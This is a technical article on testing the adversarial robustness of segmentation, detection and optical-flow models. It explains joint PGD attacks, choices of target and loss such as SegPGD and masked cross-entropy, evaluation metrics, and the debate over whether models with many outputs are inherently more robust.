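# Testing the adversarial robustness of vision models with many outputs

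## Vision models with many outputs and how they are attacked

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, such as "robin" or "pedestrian". Other vision models make thousands or millions. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, an object detector scores a large set of possible object locations, and an optical-flow network estimates how far each pixel has moved between two video frames. Automated driving, robotics and medical image analysis all use models with such dense output.

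These models share a weakness that researchers first studied in classifiers. Someone who knows the model can change its prediction by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the alteration an adversarial perturbation. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), gives a typical example in which the network VGG-19 recognises a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. When each pixel is changed by less than 4/255 of the brightness range, the network puts the bird in the wrong category. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that its predictions withstand such changes. Researchers usually measure this by attacking the model and counting the predictions that remain correct.

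Having many outputs makes a model's adversarial robustness harder to test and the results harder to interpret. The attacker must corrupt several hundred thousand linked predictions by altering a single image. A single-label attack targets one prediction. A joint attack optimises one perturbation to corrupt many outputs of the same model, and most of its methods come from single-label attacks.

### The single-label attack

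A classifier $f$ takes an image $X$ with correct label $y$ and returns a probability for each class. It predicts the class with the highest probability. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, an array with one number for every colour value of every pixel. The perturbation must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no colour value may change by more than the radius $\varepsilon$. With a radius of 4/255, a colour value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The attacker can change every colour value by the full radius at once.

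In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. Real attackers often know less, but a tester who wants to learn the worst case has no reason to assume they will.

The attacker also needs a quantity to maximize, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 at $p_y = 0.9$, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

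The standard way to do so is projected gradient descent (PGD). Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write its update as

$$\delta^{(i+1)} = P_\varepsilon\Big(\delta^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(f(X+\delta^{(i)}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

- $\delta^{(i)}$ is the perturbation after $i$ steps. It starts at zero, or at random values within the radius.
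- $\nabla_X L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: for each colour value, how steeply the loss rises or falls as that value goes up.
- $\mathrm{sign}$ discards the steepness and keeps the direction, $+1$ or $-1$.
- $\alpha$ is the step size, so every colour value moves by the same amount.
- $P_\varepsilon$ is the projection. It returns any entry that has gone beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ to the limit. Implementations also keep the altered image within the valid colour range.

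*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) explains why PGD can ignore the steepness of the loss. Close to the image, a linear function approximates the loss fairly well. When each value in the image has its own limit, a linear function reaches its maximum when every value moves uphill to its limit, however steep the slope. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, does this in one full-size step. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, because the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the image changes.

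This attack works very quickly against an ordinary classifier. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a common network for the ImageNet photograph collection, at a radius of 4/255 with steps a quarter of that size. The attack took three steps on the median image. It can take thousands on some images when the model has a defence.

### What models with many outputs produce

A segmentation model computes a score for every class at every pixel and assigns each pixel its highest-scoring class. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes, has 19 classes. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) uses Cityscapes images at a reduced resolution of 1024 by 512. At that size, one image has 524,288 pixels and the model computes almost ten million scores. Training applies a cross-entropy loss at each pixel, treating each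 one as a small classification problem.

Object detectors work in stages. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) attacks a detector that first proposes candidate boxes of various sizes and positions and then classifies each one. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box among overlapping candidates and drops the rest. The detector proposed around 300 candidates per image at one overlap setting and around 3,000 at a looser one. Unlike a fixed pixel grid, the list of candidates depends on the image, so a perturbation can change which boxes exist as well as how the network scores them.

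An optical-flow network takes two consecutive frames and returns two numbers per pixel, the horizontal and vertical displacement. Its error is measured as a distance because it predicts displacements rather than classes. An attack on it therefore has to increase that distance, whereas an attack on a segmentation model increases the cross-entropy.

### One perturbation, a sum of losses

Xie and colleagues put classification, segmentation and detection into one scheme. Each image has a set of targets. For a classifier the set has one member, the whole image; for a segmentation model it contains all pixels, and for a detector all the candidate boxes. The joint attack then follows from the single-label attack by addition. In the notation of Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, it is

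$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{a} L\big(f(X+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ runs over the pixels, $f(X+\delta)_a$ is the model's output at pixel $a$ and $y_a$ is the correct label there. Only one $\delta$ appears in the formula, and all the terms of the sum have to share it. The altered image must again stay within the valid colour range.

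PGD can be applied to these models by replacing the single loss with this sum. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) divides the sum by the number of pixels, but this doesn't change the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and dividing by a positive number leaves the sign the same.

A joint attack can succeed partially, whereas a single-label attack succeeds once the label flips. The joint attack's objective, a sum over pixels, only approximates the number of wrong pixels, because it can also rise when pixels that are already wrong become more wrong. Croce and colleagues describe the task as flipping 100,000 or more pixel decisions at the same time, ideally in a few steps, and consider it a much harder optimisation problem than attacking a classifier.

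The difficulty comes from dependence between the outputs. They are all computed from the same altered image, through the same internal features. Each output depends on a wide patch of the image around its position, called its receptive field, and the receptive fields of neighbouring outputs largely overlap. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, concluded from this overlap that an attacker cannot choose the perturbation for each output independently. They also noted that the gradients for two pixels may point in opposite directions.

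Suppose one colour value affects the predictions at pixels A and B, and raising it increases the loss at A at a rate of 0.3 but lowers the loss at B at a rate of 0.5. The rates sum to −0.2, so PGD lowers the value to increase the total loss. This makes the prediction worse at B but slightly better at A. The conflict doesn't arise with a single-label classifier because there is only one loss to increase.

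A tester therefore cannot attack each pixel in a separate run and add up the successes. For each pixel, some perturbation within the radius might succeed, even if no single perturbation succeeds on all of them. The total would then overstate what an attacker can do to one image.

### Pixel accuracy and mIoU

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. The more common score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the tester counts true positives (TP, pixels of the class that the model labels as such), false positives (FP, other pixels that the model assigns to the class) and false negatives (FN, pixels of the class that the model misses), and computes

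$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

The mIoU is the average over classes. Testers usually add up the counts over the whole test set before dividing.

Imagine an image of ten pixels, eight of road and two of pedestrian, all of which the model labels correctly before the attack. Two different attacks each flip two pixels:

| Outcome | Pixel accuracy | Mean accuracy per class | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
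| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both pedestrian pixels become road | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Two road pixels become pedestrian | 80% | 87.5% | 62.5% |

Pixel accuracy is the same for the vanished pedestrian and the false alarm, but mean IoU differs. For the vanished pedestrian, road has an IoU of 8/10 and pedestrian has 0, which average to 40%. For the false alarm, the values are 6/8 and 2/4, which average to 62.5%. Cisse and colleagues argued that pixel accuracy is too optimistic when one class covers most of the image, and that per-class accuracy penalizes false alarms too lightly.

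Detectors have a corresponding standard score, mean average precision (mAP), which takes into account both the class and the position of the boxes.

### The first joint attacks, 2017

Joint attacks on segmentation and detection date from 2017, a few years after the first work on classifiers. Xie and colleagues used an iterative method that adds up gradients over all pixels or boxes that the model still gets right. They cut mIoU from 65.5% to 4.1% on a segmentation network with a VGG backbone, and mAP from 69.1% to 5.9% on a detector with the same backbone. As a control, they randomly shuffled the values of each perturbation before adding it to the image, which left the scores at 65.5% and 68.7%. This shows that the damage comes from how the values are arranged, not from the strength of the noise alone.

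In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried a more selective attack, which aimed to remove people from a network's segmentation of Cityscapes scenes and leave everything else unchanged. At a radius of about 10/255, they hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background. The outputs are evidently independent enough for an attacker to change the predictions in one region while leaving most of those nearby intact. They then kept only the part of the perturbation that lay on the people. This could still hide a majority of the person pixels, but at small radii it hid fewer than the full perturbation did. Changes to the surroundings had therefore contributed to the attack, as expected if receptive fields overlap.

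Metzen and colleagues then turned to universal perturbations, single noise patterns that work on images the attacker has never seen. One such pattern made the network return nearly the same street scene whatever the camera showed. Cisse and colleagues designed their Houdini attack to target the mIoU score itself. Since mIoU has no usable gradient, the attack maximises a differentiable substitute that stays close to it. It halved the mIoU with perturbations about 30% less noticeable than those made with the ordinary training loss. Late that year Arnab and colleagues published the first broad comparison, covering eight segmentation architectures, and found that the network with the best scores on clean images was not the most robust.

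### What a failed attack proves

The attacks of 2017 mostly succeeded, and a successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, since anyone can check the perturbed image. Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Doldo and colleagues define a classifier's robust accuracy as the share of images that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Computing this is generally intractable, so an attack searches for a perturbation that causes an error, and it may miss one that exists. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

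If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 30 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a second attack succeeds on another 20, the bound drops to 40%, though the model has not changed. The true figure could still be zero. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes a given output. Joint attacks also give only upper bounds. If 70% of pixels are still correct after the attack, a better perturbation may leave far fewer correct.

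A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and a researcher with a new defence has an incentive to stop there. For example, earlier work had tested a defended segmentation model, a version of PSPNet, with attack settings much like those used for classifiers. Gu and colleagues attacked the same model with 100 steps and brought its mIoU on Cityscapes close to zero.

For classifiers, some evidence suggests that the bound is fairly tight in practice. Doldo and colleagues report that plain PGD on ImageNet typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy given by a combination of attacks that needs much more computation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that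 attacks that use only gradients will rarely do much better. Both findings concern models that output a single label, so they don't show that PGD on a loss summed over half a million pixels gets equally close to the worst case.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a partial safeguard against weak attacks. The tester modifies the defended model so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then runs the original attack on the modified model. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support any claim about the unmodified defence.

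The main defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it, on average over the training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their best model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. This training takes more computation than ordinary training because every step includes a multi-step attack. Segmentation takes still more, and Croce and colleagues needed both longer training and up to five attack steps per update to get satisfactory robustness.

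Some defences raise the score after an attack through gradient masking: the model's gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples, so the model looks robust when it isn't. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. For instance, a network whose output probabilities saturate can have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives PGD no direction to follow even though adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Using attacks that worked around the useless gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarial training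 of Mądry and colleagues remained effective, with a score of 47% after attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, one of which is a single-step attack that does more damage than an iterative one, since an iterative attack with the same access and radius should be stronger. Arnab and colleagues had seen this pattern on Cityscapes, where single-step attacks at large radii appeared to beat iterative ones against undefended networks. They suspected that a property of the dataset was the cause. The iterative attack may equally well have got stuck, in which case its scores made those networks look more robust than they were.

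## Choosing the target: one output, one object or the whole scene

Before choosing a loss or a number of steps, a tester has to decide which outputs the attack should change. For a classifier, the goal is either any wrong label or one particular wrong label. For a segmentation model, the attack may aim to change the labels of a single pixel, all the pixels of one cyclist or the whole street scene. The same network at the same perturbation radius can look fragile for one target and fairly robust for another.

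### The possible targets

Most targets fit one formula, which gives every output $a$ a weight $w_a$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_a w_a\, L\big(f(X+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big).$$

If every weight is 1, this is the joint attack on the whole scene, which is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. If the weight is 1 on one pixel or object and 0 elsewhere, the attacker tries to change the output for that pixel or object and ignores the effect on the rest. A classifier has a single output, so these choices all reduce to the single-label attack.

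Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, draw the same distinction for multi-task models, which compute several kinds of output, such as segmentation and depth, from one shared backbone network. In their example, an attacker who makes the model misjudge the colour of a traffic light may cause an accident even if every other prediction is right. They also point out that attacking one task damages that task more than attacking all tasks at once, because the perturbation only has to affect that task.

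An attacker may also want to leave the rest of the output unchanged, so that nobody notices the attack. Fischer and colleagues did this when they removed people from street scenes and kept the background. Guo et al. (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks*, extended the aim to multi-task models by attacking one task while preserving performance on the others. Their attack was about as effective as one without this constraint, and in some cases more effective. In those cases the unconstrained attack must have failed to find the best perturbation, because adding a constraint can't improve on the best one.

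In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label $t_a$ for every pixel and lowers the loss towards it. Croce and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph from ADE20K, a varied collection of everyday scenes, using "grass" or "sky" as the target label for every pixel. At a radius of 2/255 the attack completely altered the output of an ordinary model but barely affected one that they had trained adversarially. They used this attack only for illustration and ran their tests untargeted. Untargeted attacks suit a worst-case score because any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack has to produce a particular label at each pixel, so its failure is weaker evidence that the model is robust.

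In practice, though, a targeted attack is sometimes the better search method. Arnab and colleagues compared the segmentation network FCN8s with CRF-RNN, which is the same network plus a conditional random field (CRF), a final stage that encourages similar nearby pixels to share a label. CRF-RNN looked much more robust under untargeted attacks. They traced this to its confidence, since its top class had an average probability of 99.1%, against 95.2% for FCN8s. A very confident correct prediction has a tiny loss and gives the attack little gradient to follow. When they instead pushed each pixel towards its least likely class, the loss started high and the gradient was strong. The two networks barely differed under this attack, because the CRF had only masked the gradients.

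A tester who targets the whole scene must decide which pixels to include. Segmentation benchmarks commonly leave background-class pixels out of their scores. Croce and colleagues count them, arguing that an attacker can't realistically confine an attack to the other pixels. The tester must also choose between counting how many outputs are wrong on average and checking whether all of them are wrong at once. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) reports both figures for attacks that use one image to fool four classifiers. On a segmentation model, an attack fails the all-at-once criterion if even one pixel is still classified correctly, and testers generally report averages.

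### Separate worst cases and the shared perturbation

How much does an attacker lose by having to use one perturbation for everything? Let $c_a(\delta)$ be 1 if pixel $a$ is still correct under the perturbation $\delta$, and 0 if it is wrong. For an image of $N$ pixels, with every minimum taken over the perturbations within the radius,

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_a c_a(\delta)\ \ \ge\ \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_a\ \min_{\delta}\, c_a(\delta).$$

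The left side is the lowest accuracy that one shared perturbation can reach. The right side is the average of the worst cases when every pixel gets its own perturbation.

To prove this, let $\delta$ be any perturbation within the radius. At each pixel, $c_a(\delta)$ is at least the smallest value that any such perturbation achieves there. Averaging over pixels preserves this inequality, so the accuracy under $\delta$ is at least the right side. This holds for every $\delta$, including the most damaging one. The two sides are equal only if a single perturbation achieves the worst case at every pixel.

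Suppose an image has three pixels and only two perturbations within the radius change any prediction:

| Perturbation | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | wrong | wrong | correct | 1/3 |
| Second | correct | correct | wrong | 2/3 |
| Each pixel's own worst case | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

An attacker can flip any single pixel in this image, but the best joint attack still leaves one in three correct. The 33% measures how much of the scene survives a joint attack, but it doesn't mean that a third of the pixels are safe. If pixel C lies on a traffic light, an attacker targeting the traffic light can use the second perturbation. Collective certificates use this difference between separate and joint attacks to prove how many outputs must survive.

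The inequality compares true worst-case accuracies, and an attack gives only upper bounds on these, but testers can still use it as a quick check. If separate attacks on each pixel leave more pixels correct than the joint attack did, the separate attacks are too weak, because the joint perturbation was available to each of them.

### How far the gradients agree

The size of the gap depends on how much the outputs want the same change to the image. Take $M$ outputs whose loss gradients $r_1, \dots, r_M$ all have length $g$, and let every pair have the correlation $\rho$, so that $r_i \cdot r_j = \rho g^2$. Here $\rho$ is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Squaring the length of the mean gradient gives $M$ terms of size $g^2$ and $M(M-1)$ terms of size $\rho g^2$:

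$$\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} r_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{M g^2 + M(M-1)\rho g^2}{M^2}, \qquad \text{so the length is}\quad g\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

| Number of outputs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32g | 0.44g | 0.74g | g |
| 100 | 0.10g | 0.33g | 0.71g | g |
| 10,000 | 0.01g | 0.32g | 0.71g | g |

For small perturbations, the loss is nearly linear, so an attacker who may change the image by a total length $r$ can raise the average loss by about $r$ times the length of the mean gradient. With 100 uncorrelated outputs, a joint attack raises the average loss by a tenth of what a dedicated attack could achieve on one output. At a correlation of 0.5, it achieves 71%, and going from 100 outputs to 10,000 makes almost no difference. This is because, for a positive $\rho$, the length of the mean gradient never falls below $g\sqrt{\rho}$, however many outputs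 the model has.

The argument assumes a limit on the perturbation's total length (an ℓ2 limit). Most tests of segmentation models use an ℓ∞ limit, which restricts each colour value separately, and there perpendicular gradients may not weaken the attack. Imagine two outputs, each of which depends on a different colour value with slope 1. Their gradients are perpendicular, so the mean gradient has length 0.71. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1, the attacker moves both values by 0.71 and each loss rises by 0.71. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 1, the attacker moves both values by 1 and each loss rises by 1. Attacking outputs with separate receptive fields together therefore weakens the attack on each under an ℓ2 limit but not under an ℓ∞ limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker loses out only where raising two outputs' losses requires moving the same colour value in opposite directions.

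### Are models with many outputs harder to fool?

Some researchers concluded from reasoning like this that models with many outputs are inherently more robust than classifiers. Mao and colleagues cite Arnab and colleagues as having shown this for segmentation, but Arnab and colleagues compared segmentation networks only with each other and tested no classifiers. For each of eight architectures, they divided the IoU on attacked images by the IoU on clean ones, then compared the ratios. When they write of inherent robustness, they mean properties that distinguish one segmentation network from another, such as processing the image at several resolutions.

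Their attacks were also short, with five steps at a radius of 4/255 and ten at 8/255. Even so, the most robust network, a three-resolution version of Deeplab v2, kept only 21.5% of its IoU after the ten-step attack towards the least likely class. At a radius of 0.25/255, too small to change most colour values once they are rounded to whole numbers, every network lost at least 9%, so it is hard to conclude from these results that segmentation resists attack.

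The theory comes from Mao and colleagues, who define a model's vulnerability as the average rise in its loss under the worst perturbation and approximate it by the length of the gradient. They derive a more general form of the formula above, which allows a different correlation for each pair of tasks. For $M$ independent tasks, vulnerability falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$. They conclude that several tasks together are more robust than each one alone unless the tasks are perfectly correlated. They treat each pixel a segmentation model labels as a task and offer the theorem as a formal explanation of why segmentation is robust.

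The theorem shows that each additional output makes it harder to attack all the outputs at once, but it does not show that a single pixel is harder to attack. This result restates the shared-perturbation inequality in terms of slopes.

Their first experiment has the same limit, because it changed the target but not the network. They took a segmentation network already trained on Cityscapes, picked random subsets of its output pixels and measured vulnerability on those pixels only, averaging over 20 draws. As the subset grew, the norm of the joint gradient fell and accuracy after FGSM and PGD attacks rose. The improvement was fastest for the first few pixels, which tend to lie far apart, and slowed as the sample filled up with neighbours whose gradients are correlated. This fits the formula well. The experiment shows that a few scattered pixels are easier to corrupt than thousands, but not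 whether a network with thousands of outputs is safer than a network with one.

Mao and colleagues also claim, more surprisingly, that training on an extra task protects the main task even when the attacker targets only the main task. Their theorem doesn't cover this case. They tested the claim on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes labeled for many tasks, by training 110 models on pairs drawn from 11 tasks. Under a 50-step PGD attack at a radius of 4/255, the main task did better in 90 of the 110 pairs than in a model trained on it alone, with an average relative improvement of about 10%. In the best case for segmentation, adding depth estimation raised the mIoU under attack from 13.4% to 19.3%.

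Two details weaken this result. The researchers tried two weights for the extra task, 0.1 and 0.01, and kept whichever gave the better score under attack, so each pair of tasks had two chances to beat a baseline that had one. The gains are also small, at about one point in the example below, where changing the attack makes a difference of about five. On Cityscapes, a network trained only on segmentation had an mIoU of 10.2% after 100 steps of PGD and 5.0% after 100 steps of Houdini, the attack aimed at mIoU. Training it to reconstruct the input image as well raised these figures to 11.2% and 6.2%. Adversarial training raised the Houdini score much more, to 17.1%, and a depth task then added another 2.4 points.

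Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study on a larger scale, with 935 combinations of tasks from the same dataset. The earlier conclusions held under an ℓ2 limit, but under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, extra tasks did not reliably improve robustness, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. With two larger backbones, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than the corresponding single-task models. The difference between the two limits would be expected if many gradients are perpendicular because they depend on different parts of the image, but the study did not test this explanation.

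The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ghamizi and colleagues found the benefit unreliable at radii above 4/255, while Mao and colleagues ran their 110 pairs at 4/255. Ghamizi's group also weighted all tasks equally in its basic setup, whereas Mao's group gave the extra task a small weight.

The deeper disagreement is about whether the number of tasks matters at all. The $1/\sqrt{M}$ result assumes that all gradients are about equally long. Suppose a model's one task has a gradient of length 1 and the designer adds a second, perpendicular one of length 5. The mean gradient then has length $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1+25} \approx 2.5$, and the model has become more vulnerable by this measure. Mao and colleagues had met such a case themselves: adding depth estimation lengthened the joint gradient, which they put down to the large range of depth values. Ghamizi and colleagues made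 it the centre of their account. For equally weighted tasks they proved that adding task $N+1$ raises the vulnerability by at most

$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}\|r_{N+1}\| + \max_{i \le N}\mathbb{E}\|r_i\|\Big),$$

which depends on how fragile the new task and the most fragile existing task are, and not on how many tasks there are. This is only a ceiling, so the proof doesn't show that vulnerability actually rises. The experiments have to show that, and in them it often did. In the four combinations that they plot, the largest contribution came from adding segmentation, the very task that was supposed to be robust by nature. Some of this may be a matter of units, because the total adds a cross-entropy for segmentation to absolute errors for the other tasks.

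Ghamizi and colleagues then tried adjusting the task weights during training, which made the models harder for PGD to attack but did not make them more robust. They measured the relative growth in a task's error under attack. With PGD, segmentation error grew by 82% to 97% in equally weighted models, but by only 52% to 58% in models with tuned weights. With APGD, the version of PGD that adapts its own step size, it grew by around 90% in both. A second attack, which rebalances the tasks at each step, also erased the advantage of tuned weights.

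They concluded that the only remedy is to add tasks that are hard to attack, and that every task they examined had at least one helpful partner. Edge detection is an exception in their own figures. Under APGD, the error of the equally weighted edge-detection model grew about 82-fold when it was trained alone and between 135-fold and 172-fold with any partner. Later work gives some support to the narrower claim that well-chosen tasks can help. *GAT* (2023) combines adversarial training with selected auxiliary tasks and reports 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than eight other adversarial training methods.

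Researchers still disagree in 2026 about whether producing many outputs makes a vision model more robust. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats the positive effect of multi-task learning on robustness as fairly well established. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) call the inherent robustness of segmentation a "mistaken belief" that arose from early attacks with poorly suited losses. They hold that segmentation models are as vulnerable as classifiers once the attacks are strong enough. Their experiments cover only segmentation models, so a direct comparison with classifiers is still missing.

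Work from 2025 on foundation models, large pre-trained networks that many applications share as a backbone, suggests that separate tasks may fail together. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) distorts the backbone's internal features as much as possible, without targeting any output, and then measures the damage to several tasks that depend on them. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) applies a similar attack to DINOv2, a widely used backbone. The attack significantly increased depth-estimation error, though it did not outperform an attack designed for depth. If one distortion of the shared features harms many tasks, an attacker gains more from it than we would expect from the case of uncorrelated gradients.

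A fair test of the original claim would give a classifier and a segmentation model the same backbone and training data, and attack both as hard as possible. Researchers would also have to decide how many wrong pixels count as one wrong label, and the result may depend on that choice. The segmentation model will probably look more fragile than the classifier if one wrong pixel is enough, and more robust if every pixel has to be wrong.

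### Matching the target to the security question

A tester can avoid that problem by starting from what an attacker might want and choosing the target accordingly.

| Security question | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone make a classifier mislabel this image? | Its single label | Share of images still correct |
| Can someone hide this pedestrian or change this traffic light? | The chosen object, with no constraint on the rest | Share of objects that survive an attack of their own |
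| Can someone do so without visible errors elsewhere? | The chosen object, with the other outputs preserved | Damage to the object and to the rest, reported separately |
| Can someone make the model report a scene of their choosing? | A chosen label for every pixel | Share of pixels that take the chosen label |
| How much of the scene can one perturbation destroy? | Every output, with any wrong label | Pixel accuracy or mIoU |

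Published robustness scores for segmentation mostly measure attacks on the whole scene, but many of the accidents that people worry about involve an error on a single object. A high whole-scene score can't replace a test of single objects, both because of the inequality and because small objects contribute little to an average over pixels. Testing objects one by one takes more computation, since a street scene with 30 road users needs 30 separate attacks instead of one. A tester may therefore have to attack only a sample of the objects that matter most.

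## Choosing the loss to maximise over all pixels

To test a whole scene, the attacker needs an objective that rises as more pixels are misclassified. The simplest choice is the sum of every pixel's cross-entropy, but this can also rise at pixels that are already misclassified. A single-label attack avoids this problem by stopping once the label flips. When Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet, misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total loss.

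Since 2022 researchers have proposed several replacements. All give less weight to pixels that are already wrong, but they differ in how abruptly they reduce that weight and in which correct pixels they favour.

### Where the cross-entropy gradient goes

Let $u_{ak}$ be the network's score for class $k$ at pixel $a$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. By the chain rule, the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the image is

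$$\nabla_X \sum_a L_a = \sum_a \sum_k \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial u_{ak}}\, \nabla_X u_{ak}.$$

The second factor describes how the scores respond to the image and depends only on the network. The loss affects only the first factor, so we can compare two losses by how large they make that factor at each pixel.

For cross-entropy, the derivative is $p_y - 1$ for the score of the correct class $y$ and $p_k$ for any other class $k$. The squared length of this gradient is therefore $(1-p_y)^2$ plus the sum of the squared wrong-class probabilities. Those probabilities add up to $1-p_y$. Their squares have the smallest sum when all the wrong classes are equally likely, and the sum can't exceed $1-p_y$ because no probability is greater than 1. With $K$ classes, this gives the bounds that Croce and colleagues proved:

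$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y).$$

Both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls. A pixel that the model labels correctly with high confidence contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The largest contributions come from pixels where the model gives the true class almost no probability.

A model with two classes might give the true classes of four pixels probabilities of 0.95, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.01, so that it labels the first two pixels correctly and the last two wrongly. With two classes the lower bound is exact, so the gradient at each pixel has length $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. The four pixels contribute about 2%, 18%, 36% and 44% of the sum of these lengths, so about 80% comes from pixels where the attack has already succeeded.

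The damage can be worse than these shares suggest, because PGD keeps only the sign of the summed gradient. Suppose all four pixels are equally sensitive to one colour value. Raising it increases the loss at the two correct pixels, and lowering it increases the loss at the two wrong ones. The correct pixels contribute 0.45 to the summed gradient and the wrong ones contribute -1.79, so PGD lowers the value by a full step. This increases the loss at pixels that are already wrong and makes the correct pixels harder to flip.

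### Switching the weight when a pixel flips

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, splits the sum into correct and wrong pixels and weights the two parts differently:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{correct}} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong}} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. At the first step $\lambda$ is 0 and only correct pixels count. It reaches a quarter halfway through and just under a half at the end, when all pixels count almost equally again. In the four-pixel example, the pixel at 0.6 supplies 89% of the gradient at the first step and 38% halfway through.

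Gu and colleagues found that keeping $\lambda$ at 0 throughout works poorly because the attack loses pixels it has already flipped. Suppose one step lowers the pixel at 0.6 to 0.48, which makes it wrong. The pixel drops out of the loss, and the next step, which is based only on the remaining pixels, may raise it to 0.52. It is then correct again and returns to the loss. This cycle can repeat many times. A fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 didn't always help either. Raising $\lambda$ on a logarithmic or exponential schedule worked about as well as raising it linearly, so the exact shape of the curve seems to matter little.

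The 2017 attack of Xie and colleagues added up gradients only over targets that were still classified correctly, which is close to setting $\lambda = 0$. SegPGD did more damage than a version of that attack given the same number of gradient computations. A single-step attack, however, has no earlier successes to undo, and $\lambda = 0$ works well. On an undefended PSPNet trained on PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection with 20 object classes plus background, the single-step attack with $\lambda = 0$ cut the mIoU to 30.8%, compared with 36.8% for ordinary FGSM.

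SegPGD's advantage over PGD depends on the model. Gu and colleagues trained two PSPNets on PASCAL VOC, one with three-step attacks and the other with seven-step attacks, and then attacked each with 100 steps of PGD and of SegPGD. PGD reduced the first model's mIoU to 13.9%, and SegPGD reduced it to 9.7%. PGD reduced the second model's mIoU to 17.0%, and SegPGD reduced it to 16.2%.

Croce and colleagues nevertheless returned to $\lambda = 0$. Their masked cross-entropy multiplies each pixel's loss by 1 if the pixel is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. They acknowledged the danger of oscillation, but in their tests the masked loss was the best single loss for lowering pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 combinations of model and radius.

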